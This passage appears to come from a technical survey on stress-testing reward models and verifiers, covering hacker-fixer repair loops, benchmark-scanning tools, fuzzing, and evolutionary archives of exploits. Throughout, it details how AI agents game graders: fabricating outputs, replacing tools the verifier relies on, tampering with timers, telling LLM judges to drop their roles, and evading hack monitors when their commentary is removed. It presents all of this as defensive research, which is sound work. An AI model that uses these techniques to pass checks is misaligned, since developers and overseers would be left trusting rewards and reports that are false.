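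### Fluent attacks against unrestricted ones

Researchers seldom publish results from the same search on the same grader with and without a fluency limit, so it is hard to say exactly how much the limit lowers the maximum score. TOMPA's gibberish scored far above any ordinary answer, which suggests that the limit can lower the maximum a lot. Readable attacks still often succeed, as the language model's word swaps did against Tamber and colleagues' hardened reward models.

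*EST-PRM* (2026) supports the same conclusion for process reward models. It changed the structure of solutions but not their correctness, and models from all five families it tested were vulnerable, in different ways. High accuracy on natural solutions did not predict resistance to these edits. Fluent exploits also tend to be familiar. Tiwari and colleagues list unneeded length and agreement with the user as common examples that get worse as optimization continues.

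### When the policy moves

All of these limits refer to the policy before training, and training changes it. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. An exploit that is outside the budget at the start of training may be well inside it by the end.

Token-level evidence suggests that the starting policy is still a useful guide to what training will favor. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined positions where reinforcement learning had substantially changed a model's next-token predictions. With one training method, DAPO, the new most likely token had a probability below 1% before training in only about 5% of those positions. With another, SimpleRL, this happened in almost none. Training mostly promoted tokens that were already plausible. But a sequence of plausible tokens can still be very unlikely as a whole.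 If ten consecutive tokens each have a probability of 10%, the policy would write that sequence about once in 10 billion tries.

EleutherAI's model went from cheating 0.03% of the time to 61% during fine-tuning, which shows how much propensity can change. Four types of exploit never appeared in samples from the first three checkpoints measured, yet together reached 44% by the end. The fine-tuning data consisted of cheating solutions, so the rise was probably much faster than in ordinary reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues' result is closer to practice. A search limited to what their clean models wrote would have excluded the cheating that a small amount of contaminated data later made nearly universal.

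One response is to repeat the search as the policy changes, running best-of-n on successive checkpoints and fixing the reward model each time. Gao and colleagues' formula roughly predicts that retraining the reward model on fresh data k times at equal intervals raises the true reward by βd ln k and moves its peak k times as far from the starting policy. This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that distances add up.

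Another response is to extrapolate the drift. Goodfire's *Model diff amplification* compares a model's next-token scores before and after some training and exaggerates the change:

amplified scores = after + α × (after − before)

Suppose early training raises the probability of an exploit's key token from one in a million to one in 100,000. With α = 2, the amplified model would produce it about once in 1,000 tries, often enough to show up in a modest sample. Because the method extrapolates from the direction of early training, it would miss an exploit that the policy discovers only later.

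## Agents that attack graders and verifiers

The searches described so far mostly produce text for a neural network to score. When the reward comes from a verifier, the policy may be an agent that runs commands, edits files and installs software on the computer the verifier then inspects. An exploit can be a change to that computer, and a verifier that returns only pass or fail provides no gradient for finding one. The usual attacker is therefore a capable language-model agent instructed to cheat.

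Zhong and colleagues used such attackers to audit 1,968 tasks from five collections, including Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark, and SETA, a large set of automatically generated tasks. Each task has a written instruction, a verifier and a reference solution. The agent works at a command line inside a container, a sealed-off software copy of a computer. A task counts as hackable if an agent can earn the full reward without doing what the instruction asks.

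The attacker received the ordinary instruction plus a note telling it to look for shortcuts that pass the verifier without solving the task. It worked in the same environment as an honest agent and could not see the verifier's code. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

Agents hacked 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%), producing 3,632 recorded hacks. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset of these hacks, which has been released. More than 40,000 attempts first produced 395 candidate tasks, and further attempts and spot checks confirmed 331. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* counts 409 hackable tasks for the same 3,632 hacks. The totals also differ because the 1,968 tasks include 108 that appear in two collections. By these counts, between a sixth and a little over a fifth of the tasks are hackable.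 The true share is probably higher, because a stronger or more persistent attacker would find more.

In 62% of the hacks, the agent's submission passed the tests but contained no working logic. In 29%, the agent fabricated the expected output. Less often, it read exposed answers or test code, replaced system tools that the verifier relied on, or tampered with timers and scores. A hack can belong to several of these classes.

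Many tasks had several independent flaws. One task asked the agent to set up a virtual display. Attackers passed it by installing fake software packages, starting a fake program, or faking the tool that reports the display's settings. Patching any one of these flaws would leave the other two.

### Telling hacks from honest solutions

Agents told to cheat sometimes solve the task honestly instead. Of the 4,848 passing attempts in the dataset, 1,216 were honest solutions, and most of these came from Claude Opus 4.6. Honest solutions made up 48% of its passes, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

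A language-model judge read the record of each attempt and the verifier's output, then decided whether the agent had completed the intended task or bypassed it. The researchers manually checked the first 49 tasks with a confirmed hack and found no mistakes, but that check would not have caught hacks that the judge had labeled honest.

The judge also catches more hacks when it can read the attacker's commentary. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how suspicious each hack looked. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, it caught 82% of the hacks, but 44% when the researchers deleted the attackers' commentary and left only their actions. A policy that learns to hack in training might write no such commentary.

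*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) separates deliberate reward hacking from cases where wrong work passes because the verifier is too weak to detect the mistake. The difference matters for judging a model's conduct, but training reinforces both equally.

When a task has a reference solution, a program can compare the attacker's solution with it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) did this for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model repairs a reported bug in open-source software. The attacker wrote patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Another model then wrote a script that ran each passing patch and the reference fix on 6 to 12 inputs and compared the results.

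When the attacker saw no part of the reference fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" matched that fix except for trivial differences. The shortest patch that passes the tests for a small bug is often the correct one, though the attacker may also have memorized some fixes from its training data.

The share of tasks found to be hackable depended heavily on the attacker. On 22% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found passing patches that behaved differently from the reference fix, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them on 58%. Both attackers saw the first 30 lines of the fix, which a policy in training would not see. Without those lines, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32%. Different behavior isn't always wrong, and counting only inputs that the bug report describes lowers the rates with the 30 lines to 8% for Sonnet 4 and 22% for Sonnet 5.5.

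### The hacker-fixer loop

Finding a hack doesn't repair the verifier, and a patch for one exploit often leaves another open. Zhong and colleagues automated the repair with three agents: a hacker, a fixer and a solver. The loop works on one task as follows:

1. The solver tries the original task honestly, up to four times. If it never passes, the researchers drop the task, because they would have no way to tell whether a patch had made it impossible.
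2. The hacker gets up to three attempts to earn the reward without doing the task. Before each new attempt, it can read summaries of the failed ones. If all three fail, the loop stops and labels the task robust.
3. The fixer studies the successful hack and edits a copy of the verifier or the environment to block it. It can also report that the hacker solved the task honestly, in which case nothing changes.
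4. The solver tries the task honestly against the patched verifier. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the loop discards the patch and gives the fixer the record of the failure.
5. The hacker attacks the new verifier, for up to ten rounds in all.

Without the solver, the fixer could block every attack by rejecting everything.

Two additions widen the search without a stronger hacker. One is a pool of defenses shared across tasks. Tasks in a benchmark often use the same testing code, so a flaw in that code affects all of them. A fixer that finds a general defense can add it to a repository that the fixers on the other tasks read. If new defenses have arrived, a task skips the attack in its next round and installs them instead. No task may skip two attacks in a row, so each one keeps contributing its own hacks.

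The other addition lets the hacker read the verifier's code. Its instructions forbid tricks that nobody could plausibly discover without the code, such as overwriting a particular internal variable by name. The researchers recommend removing this access for the last two of the ten rounds, to check that the final verifier also resists an attacker who can't see its code.

### Results on two benchmarks

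Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, as both hacker and fixer, then tested the repaired verifiers against stronger models that could not see the code.

In KernelBench, models write GPU programs and are rewarded for matching a reference program's output in less time. The researchers collected 15 exploits from public reports and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to carry them out. Its attack success rate over 133 attempts fell from 62% with the original verifier to 0% with the repaired one. Without hints, Gemini's rate fell from 76% to 0%, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 61% to 0%.

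These results all come from one task, matrix multiplication, though the benchmark's 100 basic tasks share their testing code. The researchers generated the attacks once and rescored the same submissions against each version of the verifier. They argue that an attacker who can't see the verifier and gets no feedback would submit the same programs to every version. A policy in training does get feedback through its reward on which submissions still pass.

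On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro without hints or code fell from 39% to 17%, or from 32% to 13% excluding honest solutions. Eight known exploits devised by people, which tamper with the software the verifier depends on, were harder to stop. Their success rate fell only from 50% to 39%.

The researchers repeated the experiment without one or both additions. This table gives Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rates and, for Terminal-Bench, the share of its honest attempts that passed. The table's starting rates for Terminal-Bench are averages of three runs, so they differ slightly from those above.

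| Loop | KernelBench, known exploits | KernelBench, no hints | Terminal-Bench, known exploits | Terminal-Bench, no hints | Terminal-Bench, honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 76% | 52% | 42% | 79% |
| Neither addition | 52% | 20% | – | – | – |
| Shared pool only | 6% | 0% | 56% | 22% | 77% |
| Code access only | 2% | 0% | 46% | 24% | 73% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 40% | 17% | 65% |

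With neither addition, the KernelBench loop stopped after two rounds and labeled the task robust, although half of the known exploits still worked. The label means only that one hacker failed to find more exploits. With both additions, the hacker was still finding new exploits after 14 rounds.

On Terminal-Bench, the pool alone slightly raised the success rate of known exploits. The hacker without code access never tried that kind of attack, so the fixer never blocked it. The researchers think the defenses also added testing machinery that these exploits could hijack.

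### What 49 blind attempts missed

On a KernelBench task about averaging blocks of numbers, a hacker slowed down the reference program by making it do useless work before each timed run, and the verifier reported a speedup of 93,862 times. Hackers found this trick twice when they had the verifier's code and never in 49 attempts without it.

Attackers without the code might still find the trick, despite the 49 failures. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, all 49 would fail 61% of the time, and even a 6% chance is consistent with the result. A policy that used the trick in 1% of its answers would produce it two or three times in every batch of 256. Code access therefore makes up for a stress test having far fewer attempts than a training run.

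*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* confirms on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks that repairs work better when the loop's hacker can read the code. GPT-5.6-Luna ran the loop, and the much stronger Claude Opus 5 then attacked the repaired verifiers. Without hints or code, Opus 5 succeeded in 26% of its attempts when the loop's hacker could not read the code, and in 12% when the hacker could.

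### A separate machine for grading

The newer version of the loop starts by moving the verifier to its own container. Originally, the verifier ran on the machine that the agent had been free to alter. Now only output files on a specified list pass to the verifier's container, and the fixer can shorten that list. The loop then runs for up to 15 rounds. The table gives the share of Opus 5's attempts that succeeded on the 102 tasks.

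| Verifier | Honest attempts | Attacks, no hints | Attacks, known exploits | Attacks, verifier's code visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 70% | 95% | 99% |
| Separate machine | 94% | 30% | 18% | 96% |
| Separate machine and loop | 91% | 12% | 5% | 63% |

Running the verifier on a separate machine alone stopped most of the known exploits, since they work by altering the machine on which the verifier runs. It made almost no difference against an attacker who could read the code. The loop lowered that attacker's success rate, but with three attempts per task Opus 5 could still hack 72% of the tasks.

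Repeated repairs also worked better than a single large one. When the researchers collected up to 15 successful attacks on each task and had the fixer respond to all of them at once, attacks with the code visible then succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 63% after the full loop. The loop's greater use of compute may explain part of the difference, though it cost only about $1.45 per task.

On 53 KernelBench tasks, the success rate of attacks made without seeing the verifier's code fell to between 0% and 2% for all three test models. With the code visible, Opus 5 still succeeded in 81% of its attempts. The earlier 0% result on KernelBench therefore depends on keeping the code hidden.

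### Honest solutions lost to strict patches

A patch can block an exploit by rejecting anything unfamiliar, including correct work. In their first KernelBench run, Zhong and colleagues saved compute by using the fixed reference program as the solver. That program never used the standard method for loading custom GPU code, which the task's instructions demonstrate, so it still passed when the fixer blocked that method along with the exploits. The pass rate for honest attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 98% to 0%.

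One fixer identified the problem during a round without an attack and narrowed the defense, but the broad version came back from the shared pool in later rounds. The researchers then made one extra call to the fixer, giving it an honest solution that the verifier had rejected. It relaxed two checks, and the pass rate returned to 98% with no successful attacks. The result of 0% attack success without harming honest work includes this repair.

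On Terminal-Bench, the solver was a language model from the start, but the pass rate for honest attempts still fell from 76% to 65%. One task asked the agent to debug a statistical model. To stop hackers from faking a successful fit, the fixer added a check that compared the program's gradients with a reference. The check also rejected solutions that added regularization, a common way to prevent overfitting.

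Over-strict grader patches can make hacking worse. If a patch rejects honest solutions but misses one exploit, GRPO will reinforce that exploit more strongly than before, because fewer answers in each group pass.

The newer loop uses three safeguards. A reviewer rejects patches that change what the task requires, every known honest solution must still pass, and a new solver must succeed without help. With these safeguards, 91% of Opus 5's honest attempts passed, compared with 71% without them. Attacks with the code visible succeeded more often, 63% compared with 58%.

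The new solver can catch errors that old solutions miss. On one image-classification task, a patch passed all 11 stored solutions but dropped a file that a new, equally valid solution needed. The solver failed, and the fixer restored the file while keeping the new checks.

Running the tests is a better way to check a repair than asking a judge. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block known exploits in bug-fixing tasks, and 62% of the usable ones failed on the reference fix. In one run, a judge reported that the new tests had repaired seven of eight hackable tasks, but running them on the exploits and the reference fixes confirmed only one repair.

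Some repairs make a verifier more lenient. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes a revision of 28 Terminal-Bench tasks, including many where the instruction and the test disagreed. The maintainers often changed the test to accept any correct solution rather than adding the test's expectations to the instruction, because that would give away part of the answer.

### Scanning a whole benchmark

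In April 2026, a UC Berkeley team audited eight well-known benchmarks for flaws that expose an entire benchmark at once. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's agent scored about 100% on six of them, 98% on another and 73% on the last, without solving a single task.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a scanning tool that directs a coding agent through three stages. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and where the grader handles anything that a submission can influence. It then checks the code for eight classes of flaw, including poor isolation, reachable answers, running untrusted code and trusting output that the submission can alter. Simple programs that search for risky patterns help with this check. Finally, the agent builds a working exploit and refines it.

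The scanning agent can read everything, but its finished exploit may use only information and actions available to a model in a normal run. This rule makes the result relevant to training, because a policy could in principle use the same exploit.

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and achieved nearly perfect scores on nine, including Terminal-Bench, where it hacked nearly all of the 89 tasks. Zhong and colleagues had found only 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 hackable. Their attackers worked on one task at a time without the code and mostly found task-specific flaws, while BenchJack attacked a weakness that all the tasks shared. Auditing tasks individually can therefore miss a flaw that affects all of them, and the percentages from the two methods measure different things.

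The Berkeley team also had a coding agent patch each benchmark, then ran BenchJack again. Almost all the original exploits failed, but BenchJack found new ones, and on most of the benchmarks the share of hackable tasks stayed above half its original level. The other four benchmarks had been better isolated from the start, and three rounds of patching brought their share below 10%, reaching 0% on WebArena and OSWorld.

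### Fuzzing a verifier

Fuzzing can stress-test a verifier without an attacking agent, by feeding it many slightly faulty inputs to see how it handles them. Ray generated wrong answers from templates, ran them through a deliberately buggy verifier and a stricter one, and examined every answer that only the buggy one accepted. Besides the math checker described earlier, Ray tested a checker for tool calls, which accepted 87% of the wrong answers, and one for code, which accepted 56%.

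Adding one check at a time showed which ones reduced false positives. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the math checker's false-positive rate from 83% to 23%, and stricter number comparison cut it to zero. A check for contradictory answers had no effect. Rejecting printed text as proof of success halved the code checker's false-positive rate, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero.

Ray also tested existing open-source checkers. One popular math checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right number without giving it as a proper final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of them but could read only 76% of the answers, compared with 90% for the first. A third checker, for tool calls, rejected all 80 wrong answers only because it could not read any of them. A low false-positive rate is therefore meaningful only alongside the share of answers the checker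 can read.

This method takes little compute and needs no GPU, but it finds only the kinds of error its templates cover. The stricter verifier used as ground truth may also have faults. The loop's hackers can invent new attacks but can overlook simple gaps in the checks.

Rajan found such gaps in a benchmark of scientific computing tasks. An agent told to cheat failed on all 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then corrupted the reference solutions' outputs in 780 ways, for example by rescaling or shuffling the numbers, and ran them through the verifiers. Five of 40 verifiers accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it accepted a table with its main results missing.

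Corrupted solutions need checking too, because some are still correct. *Veritas* (2026) reports that Terminal-Bench's official tests accepted 44 of 133 corrupted versions of its reference solutions. Fifteen of the 44 had the same effect as the original, so accepting them was correct.

### What no verifier patch can fix

A verifier can check only what it can observe. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to erase a file by overwriting it several times. Zhong and colleagues point out that, from inside a container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion. Testing the final state therefore can't show whether the agent overwrote the file, so the task needs a different environment.

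When the agent and the verifier share a machine, each patch protects one file or program while the agent still controls the rest. Wang and colleagues describe such flaws as design choices that a change in the code can't undo. Moving the verifier to another machine removes many of these flaws, but some tasks require the verifier to run the agent's work, as when KernelBench runs a submitted program to time it. After the newer loop had labeled one KernelBench task robust, Opus 5 passed it by doing the calculation on the CPU, where the GPU timer could not measure it.

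Patches also can't stop a developer from giving a model the answers, since the developer controls the system that runs the test. Zhong and colleagues exclude this kind of cheating from their study.

A developer choosing training tasks can discard the ones that are hard to repair. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that tried to earn the full reward with incomplete or incorrect solutions. The developers removed every task that it hacked. This approach rejects no honest solutions, but it shrinks the training set and removes only the tasks that the chosen attacker can hack. In Rajan's test, filtering with Claude Sonnet 4 would have removed 11 of the 49 tasks, while filtering with Claude Sonnet 5.5 would have removed about 28.

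## Evolutionary and quality-diversity search for many exploits

Developers can only patch exploits that someone has found, and patching one often leads to another. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which two teams of learning agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. It had no edges and the hiders got a head start, so the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers added boundaries and a penalty for leaving the area. The agents then learned to barricade rooms and climb over walls with ramps, as the researchers had hoped, but they also found faults in the physics simulator. Hiders pushed ramps out through the boundary wall so the seekers couldn't use them, and seekers learned to ride on boxes to get past the hiders' forts.

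The simulator had contained these faults all along, but while running away always won, exploiting them would not have increased the reward. A stress test that reports only the top exploit also leaves other flaws hidden, so the developer has to run a new search after every patch. Many tasks in *Terminal Wrench* had several independent flaws. Adv-RM's attacker kept writing similar answers, which made them less useful for retraining.

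Quality-diversity search addresses this by returning many different solutions, each the best found of its kind. It is a form of evolutionary computation, in which a program maintains a population of candidates, makes altered copies of some, scores the copies and keeps the better ones.

### How MAP-Elites works

The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out as follows:

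1. The user chooses a quality measure and a few descriptors, which are features that say what kind of solution a candidate is. For robots, quality might be speed, and the descriptors might be height and weight.
2. The user divides each descriptor into ranges. Every combination of ranges is a cell, and the grid of cells is the archive.
3. The program generates some random candidates, measures them and puts each in its cell. If two land in the same cell, the better one stays.
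4. The program picks a filled cell at random, copies its occupant and mutates the copy, meaning that it changes the copy at random. It may also combine two occupants.
5. The program measures the new candidate. If its cell is empty, or if it beats the occupant, it moves in. Otherwise the program discards it. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the budget runs out.

Candidates compete only within their own cell, so a slow, heavy robot survives as long as no other robot of its height and weight is faster.

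This variety can also help the search find the best overall solution. Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks to recognize patterns on an eight-pixel retina, with wiring cost and modularity as the descriptors. In 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites beat an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, random sampling and an earlier diversity method, even on the quality of the best network. The ancestors of good networks had often passed through distant parts of the grid, where an ordinary search would have discarded them. The paper is an early draft, and they call the data preliminary.

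### An archive of exploits

To stress-test a reward, a developer can assign each cell of the archive to a different kind of exploit and define quality as the proxy reward minus the true reward. Subtracting the true reward keeps good answers out of the archive. The second model in Adv-RM serves the same purpose.

Suppose a reward model scores written answers from 0 to 10, and a slower, more reliable check gives a true score on the same scale. One descriptor is the source of the undeserved score (padding, flattery or invented references) and the other is the fault it covers up (the answer is incomplete or wrong), which makes six cells. The developer ignores any gap between the two scores below 2, since it could be due to chance. The search starts with answers A and B and makes five mutations.

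| Answer | Copied from | Cell | Proxy | True | Gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | Padding, incomplete | 6 | 4 | 2 | Fills an empty cell |
| B | – | Flattery, wrong | 5 | 1 | 4 | Fills an empty cell |
| C | A | Padding, incomplete | 7 | 4 | 3 | Replaces A |
| D | C | Padding, wrong | 7 | 2 | 5 | Fills an empty cell |
| E | D | References, wrong | 9 | 1 | 8 | Fills an empty cell |
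| F | B | Flattery, wrong | 4 | 1 | 3 | Discarded, since B has 4 |
| G | E | References, incomplete | 7 | 6 | 1 | Discarded, gap too small |

The archive ends with B, C, D and E in four of its six cells. An ordinary search would report only E, and a developer who then trained the reward model to stop rewarding invented references would still have three exploits to fix. E also descends from A, which had a smaller gap than B, so a search that kept only the best candidate would have dropped A at the start.

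The true reward is the hardest part to evaluate at scale. The retina experiment used 10,000 evaluations per run, and few developers could collect that many human judgments. But some checks are unnecessary. True scores can't go below 0, so the gap can't exceed the proxy score. Answer F had a proxy score of 4 and needed a gap above 4 to replace B, so the program could have discarded it without checking its true score.

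With a pass-or-fail verifier, every exploit has the same gap of 1. A tie doesn't replace the exploit already in a cell, so the first one found stays there permanently. One remedy is to break ties by propensity, keeping the exploit the policy is more likely to write.

Mouret and Clune note that a cell may be empty because no candidate of that kind exists or because the search failed to produce one. Intuition is an unreliable way to tell which. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment that mapped the ways a simulated humanoid can walk, using the share of time each foot touches the ground as descriptors. The researchers had assumed that a share of zero was impossible. Once they removed a rule that ended the episode when the robot fell, it dropped to the ground and slid along on its hips, with both feet in the air nearly all the time. MAP-Elites had earlier found a similar behavior in a six-legged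 robot, which flipped onto its back.

### The record of evolved exploits

Researchers who use evolutionary search have seen it exploit scoring rules for decades, but they mostly passed the stories on by word of mouth. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, asked for first-hand accounts, received 90 and published 32. One of their four categories is misspecified fitness functions, or flawed proxy rewards. Another is "unintended debugging", in which evolution exposes a software or hardware bug nobody knew about. The accounts can't show how often this happens, because the organizers picked the best ones and researchers usually fix such a bug and rerun the experiment.

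One case in the collection concerns a filter that works like a reward. The filter, from a 2001 study of self-copying programs, was meant to block any mutation that made the programs copy themselves faster. It tested each mutant in isolation and discarded those that copied faster than their parents. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognize the test environment by its inputs and stop copying there.

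Also in 2018, Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter trained Atari-playing agents with evolution strategies, a method that randomly perturbs a network's weights and moves them toward the perturbations that score best. Their *Q\*bert* agent found a previously unreported bug. After the first level, it hopped around seemingly at random until the game stopped advancing and awarded points continuously.

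The 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues includes a clear lesson for reward design from evolved hardware. Researchers wanted a circuit that oscillates at 25,000 cycles per second and deliberately left out capacitors, which such a circuit normally needs. To get the search started, their scoring rule gave some credit for any output signal, even noise, and it measured stability over only two milliseconds. Evolution produced a circuit that scored almost perfectly but did not oscillate stably. It was a radio receiver that used the circuit board's tracks as an antenna and amplified emissions from nearby computers.

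No one designing an archive for that task would have included a cell for radio receivers. MAP-Elites searches for variety only along the descriptors its user chose, so exploits the user didn't foresee either land in cells meant for other behaviors or go unnoticed.

### Rainbow Teaming and archives led by language models

Random changes to a text mostly ruin it, but a language model can make sensible changes and aim for a particular cell. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) uses this to search for prompts that make a chatbot respond unsafely, with an archive organized by descriptors such as risk category and attack style. Each round draws one prompt from the archive and one target cell (*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2025). A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the cell, the chatbot answers it, and a judge decides whether the new prompt should occupy the cell. The method works partly because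 an attack that succeeds in one category often succeeds in another after small changes.

A single run can produce hundreds of prompts, but *Rainbow Teaming* reports that someone has to choose the descriptors in advance, that the grid size limits the number of prompts, and that the method takes a lot of compute. RainbowPlus, a 2025 successor, loosens the limit on the number of prompts by storing several in each cell.

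The first version of Rainbow Teaming ran into reward hacking itself. Dharna and colleagues report that it measured an attack's quality by a reward model's estimate that the chatbot's answer was unsafe. The search found prompts so unusual that they confused the reward model into labeling safe answers as unsafe, and the archive filled with attacks that didn't work. The researchers switched to a judge that was harder to fool because it compares two answers instead of scoring one.

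Labels are open to the same attack. ACES, a system that evolves Python puzzles, uses a language model to label the skills each puzzle needs, and these labels determine the puzzle's cell. In one experiment that started with only three puzzles, the generating model began adding code comments that described the puzzle as requiring advanced skills. The labeler repeated these descriptions, and most of the cells filled with simple, unrelated scripts. Hiding the comments from the labeler fixed the problem.

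An archive of exploits would depend on three graders: the proxy reward, the check that supplies the true reward, and the labeler that assigns cells. The search is meant to fool only the proxy. It will miss any exploit that also fools the true-reward check, just as Adv-RM misses errors that its two models share. If the search fools the labeler, one exploit will fill several cells and look like several exploits.

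### Loopholes that AlphaEvolve found

Mathematicians found some of the best-documented verifier exploits by accident. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, keeps a population of computer programs, has a language model modify the better ones, and scores the results with a user-supplied program. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025) applied it to 67 problems. It improved on the best known solutions to several, but the researchers also observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon".

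In one problem, AlphaEvolve searched for a convex polygon in which every corner is equidistant from four other corners. Terence Tao, one of the researchers, explains in *math discovery at scale* that their first verifier accepted distances that were equal to within a tiny rounding error. AlphaEvolve exploited this by placing many corners at almost the same point, so that the distances differed by less than the allowed error. The researchers then rescaled every polygon to the same width and divided each error by the square of the shortest side, which penalized crowded corners. With this score, the search found polygons in which every corner was equidistant from three others, but never four.

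Another problem asks how few triangles a large network can contain at each density of connections. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks, each giving a point on a graph. The verifier joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, where less was better. A straight line between two achievable points can pass through values that no network achieves, and the search spaced its points to exploit this, reaching a smaller area than the proven optimum. After the researchers replaced the lines with a bound that never passes below the true minimum, the search converged to the right answer.

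That impossible score shows how a developer can detect exploits without a true reward. On a task whose best honest score is known, any higher score must come from an exploit. The test misses exploits that score below that limit, and it does not work for pass-or-fail rewards, where honest work already earns the maximum.

Tao's general remedy is to score conservatively, using exact arithmetic where possible and assuming the worst wherever a measurement is uncertain. For a problem about moving the largest sofa around a corner, the verifier counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. Checking only separate moments would have let the sofa pass through walls between them.

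Graders built from language models failed in a different way. In a logic puzzle, AlphaEvolve's programs questioned three guards, each played by an inexpensive language model, to find a $110 prize. The search soon found a strategy that should have won every time, but it earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood the questions. Rewording the questions raised the average to $94. The search then found messages that told the guards to drop their assigned roles, which raised it to $110. An unreliable grader therefore encourages manipulation even when the policy can already do the task, because honest work doesn't earn the full score.

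A later AlphaEvolve study, *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), looked for a formula to show that a geometric procedure makes progress at every step. Early runs produced formulas that exploited proxies for elapsed time, such as the number of objects created so far. The researchers stopped this by giving the formula no memory. They also traced some perfect scores to weak tests or faulty scoring. *RadonBench* (2026) limits such problems by letting only four functions evolve and rechecking every result with a fixed external program.

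### Evolving rewards instead of attacking them

Researchers also use evolutionary search to improve reward functions rather than exploit them. *R²E* (2026) describes Eureka, the landmark system for this, as a cycle in which a language model proposes reward functions, trains policies on them and revises them based on the results. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) compares several successors, including REvolve, which keeps a population of reward functions and applies mutation and crossover. None of these systems builds an archive of exploits, though a reward that trains a bad policy may well be exploitable. Each candidate reward also needs its own training run, so *Beyond Scripted Search* allowed only 72 to 128 candidates per method. An exploit search keeps the reward fixed and only has to score outputs, so it can try far more candidates.

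The hacker-fixer loop's shared pool is the closest thing to an archive of exploits for training rewards, but it stores defenses rather than exploits. Nothing in it pushes the hacker to try new kinds of exploits.

A developer who builds such an archive should compare it with plain sampling. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reanalyzed logged runs on mathematics and system-optimization tasks and found that independent samples often match evolutionary search with a fraction of the tokens. In the retina experiment, random sampling also filled more cells than the ordinary evolutionary algorithm and was second only to MAP-Elites.

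Georgiev and colleagues found that runs using only the strongest language model sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a weaker one, perhaps because the weaker model produced different approaches. On a harder problem, the weaker model alone could not find the most elaborate solutions.

### How many kinds are missing

The simplest measure of thoroughness is coverage, which Mouret and Clune define as the share of fillable cells that a search fills. The small archive above filled four of six cells, so its coverage is 67% if all six are fillable. If no incomplete answer can gain from flattery, only five are fillable and coverage is 80%. The developer usually doesn't know how many cells are fillable. Coverage also depends on how finely the developer divides the grid, and it doesn't count any kind of exploit that has no cell.

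A method from statistics estimates what is missing without a grid. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Marcel Böhme brought it to software fuzzing in 2018 by treating program behaviors as species and a fuzzer's inputs as samples from the wild. If a search draws n independent samples and f₁ kinds turn up exactly once, then

chance that the next sample is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

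A kind with probability p appears exactly once in n samples with probability n × p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The chance that it is absent from the first n − 1 samples and appears in the nth is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, the same expression divided by n. Summing over all kinds gives the formula.

Suppose an attacker produces 200 successful hacks in independent attempts, and a developer sorts them into 11 kinds that occur 90, 50, 30, 12, 8, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 times. Four kinds occur once, so the chance that the next hack is of a new kind is about 4/200, or 2%, but the chance that another 100 hacks include at least one new kind is about 87%.

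The number of missing kinds is much harder to estimate. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a rough minimum of f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of kinds seen exactly once and exactly twice. Here f₁ = 4 and f₂ = 1, so the minimum is 8. If one more kind had turned up twice, it would be 4.

An estimate of zero doesn't prove that nothing is missing either, just as 49 failed attempts didn't rule out the trick of slowing KernelBench's reference program. The estimate also depends on how the developer sorts the hacks. It is 100% if every hack counts as its own kind and zero if they all count as one kind.

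The formula also assumes independent samples from a fixed source, so it can't be applied to the candidates of an evolutionary search, where each one descends from earlier ones. A developer could use the archive to find exploits and a separate batch of independent attempts to estimate what remains.

Even then, the estimate describes only what that attacker would find. Dharna and colleagues describe a task in the dungeon game *NetHack* that requires reaching a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Agents trained with earlier methods often failed, and none had found a way to cheat. A stronger agent, guided by a language model's judgments of progress, was credited with success 40% of the time. It stayed on the first level and ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which make other monsters change their appearance at random. When one of them looked like the Oracle, the reward function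 counted the task as done. Taking more samples from the earlier agents would not have hinted at this exploit.

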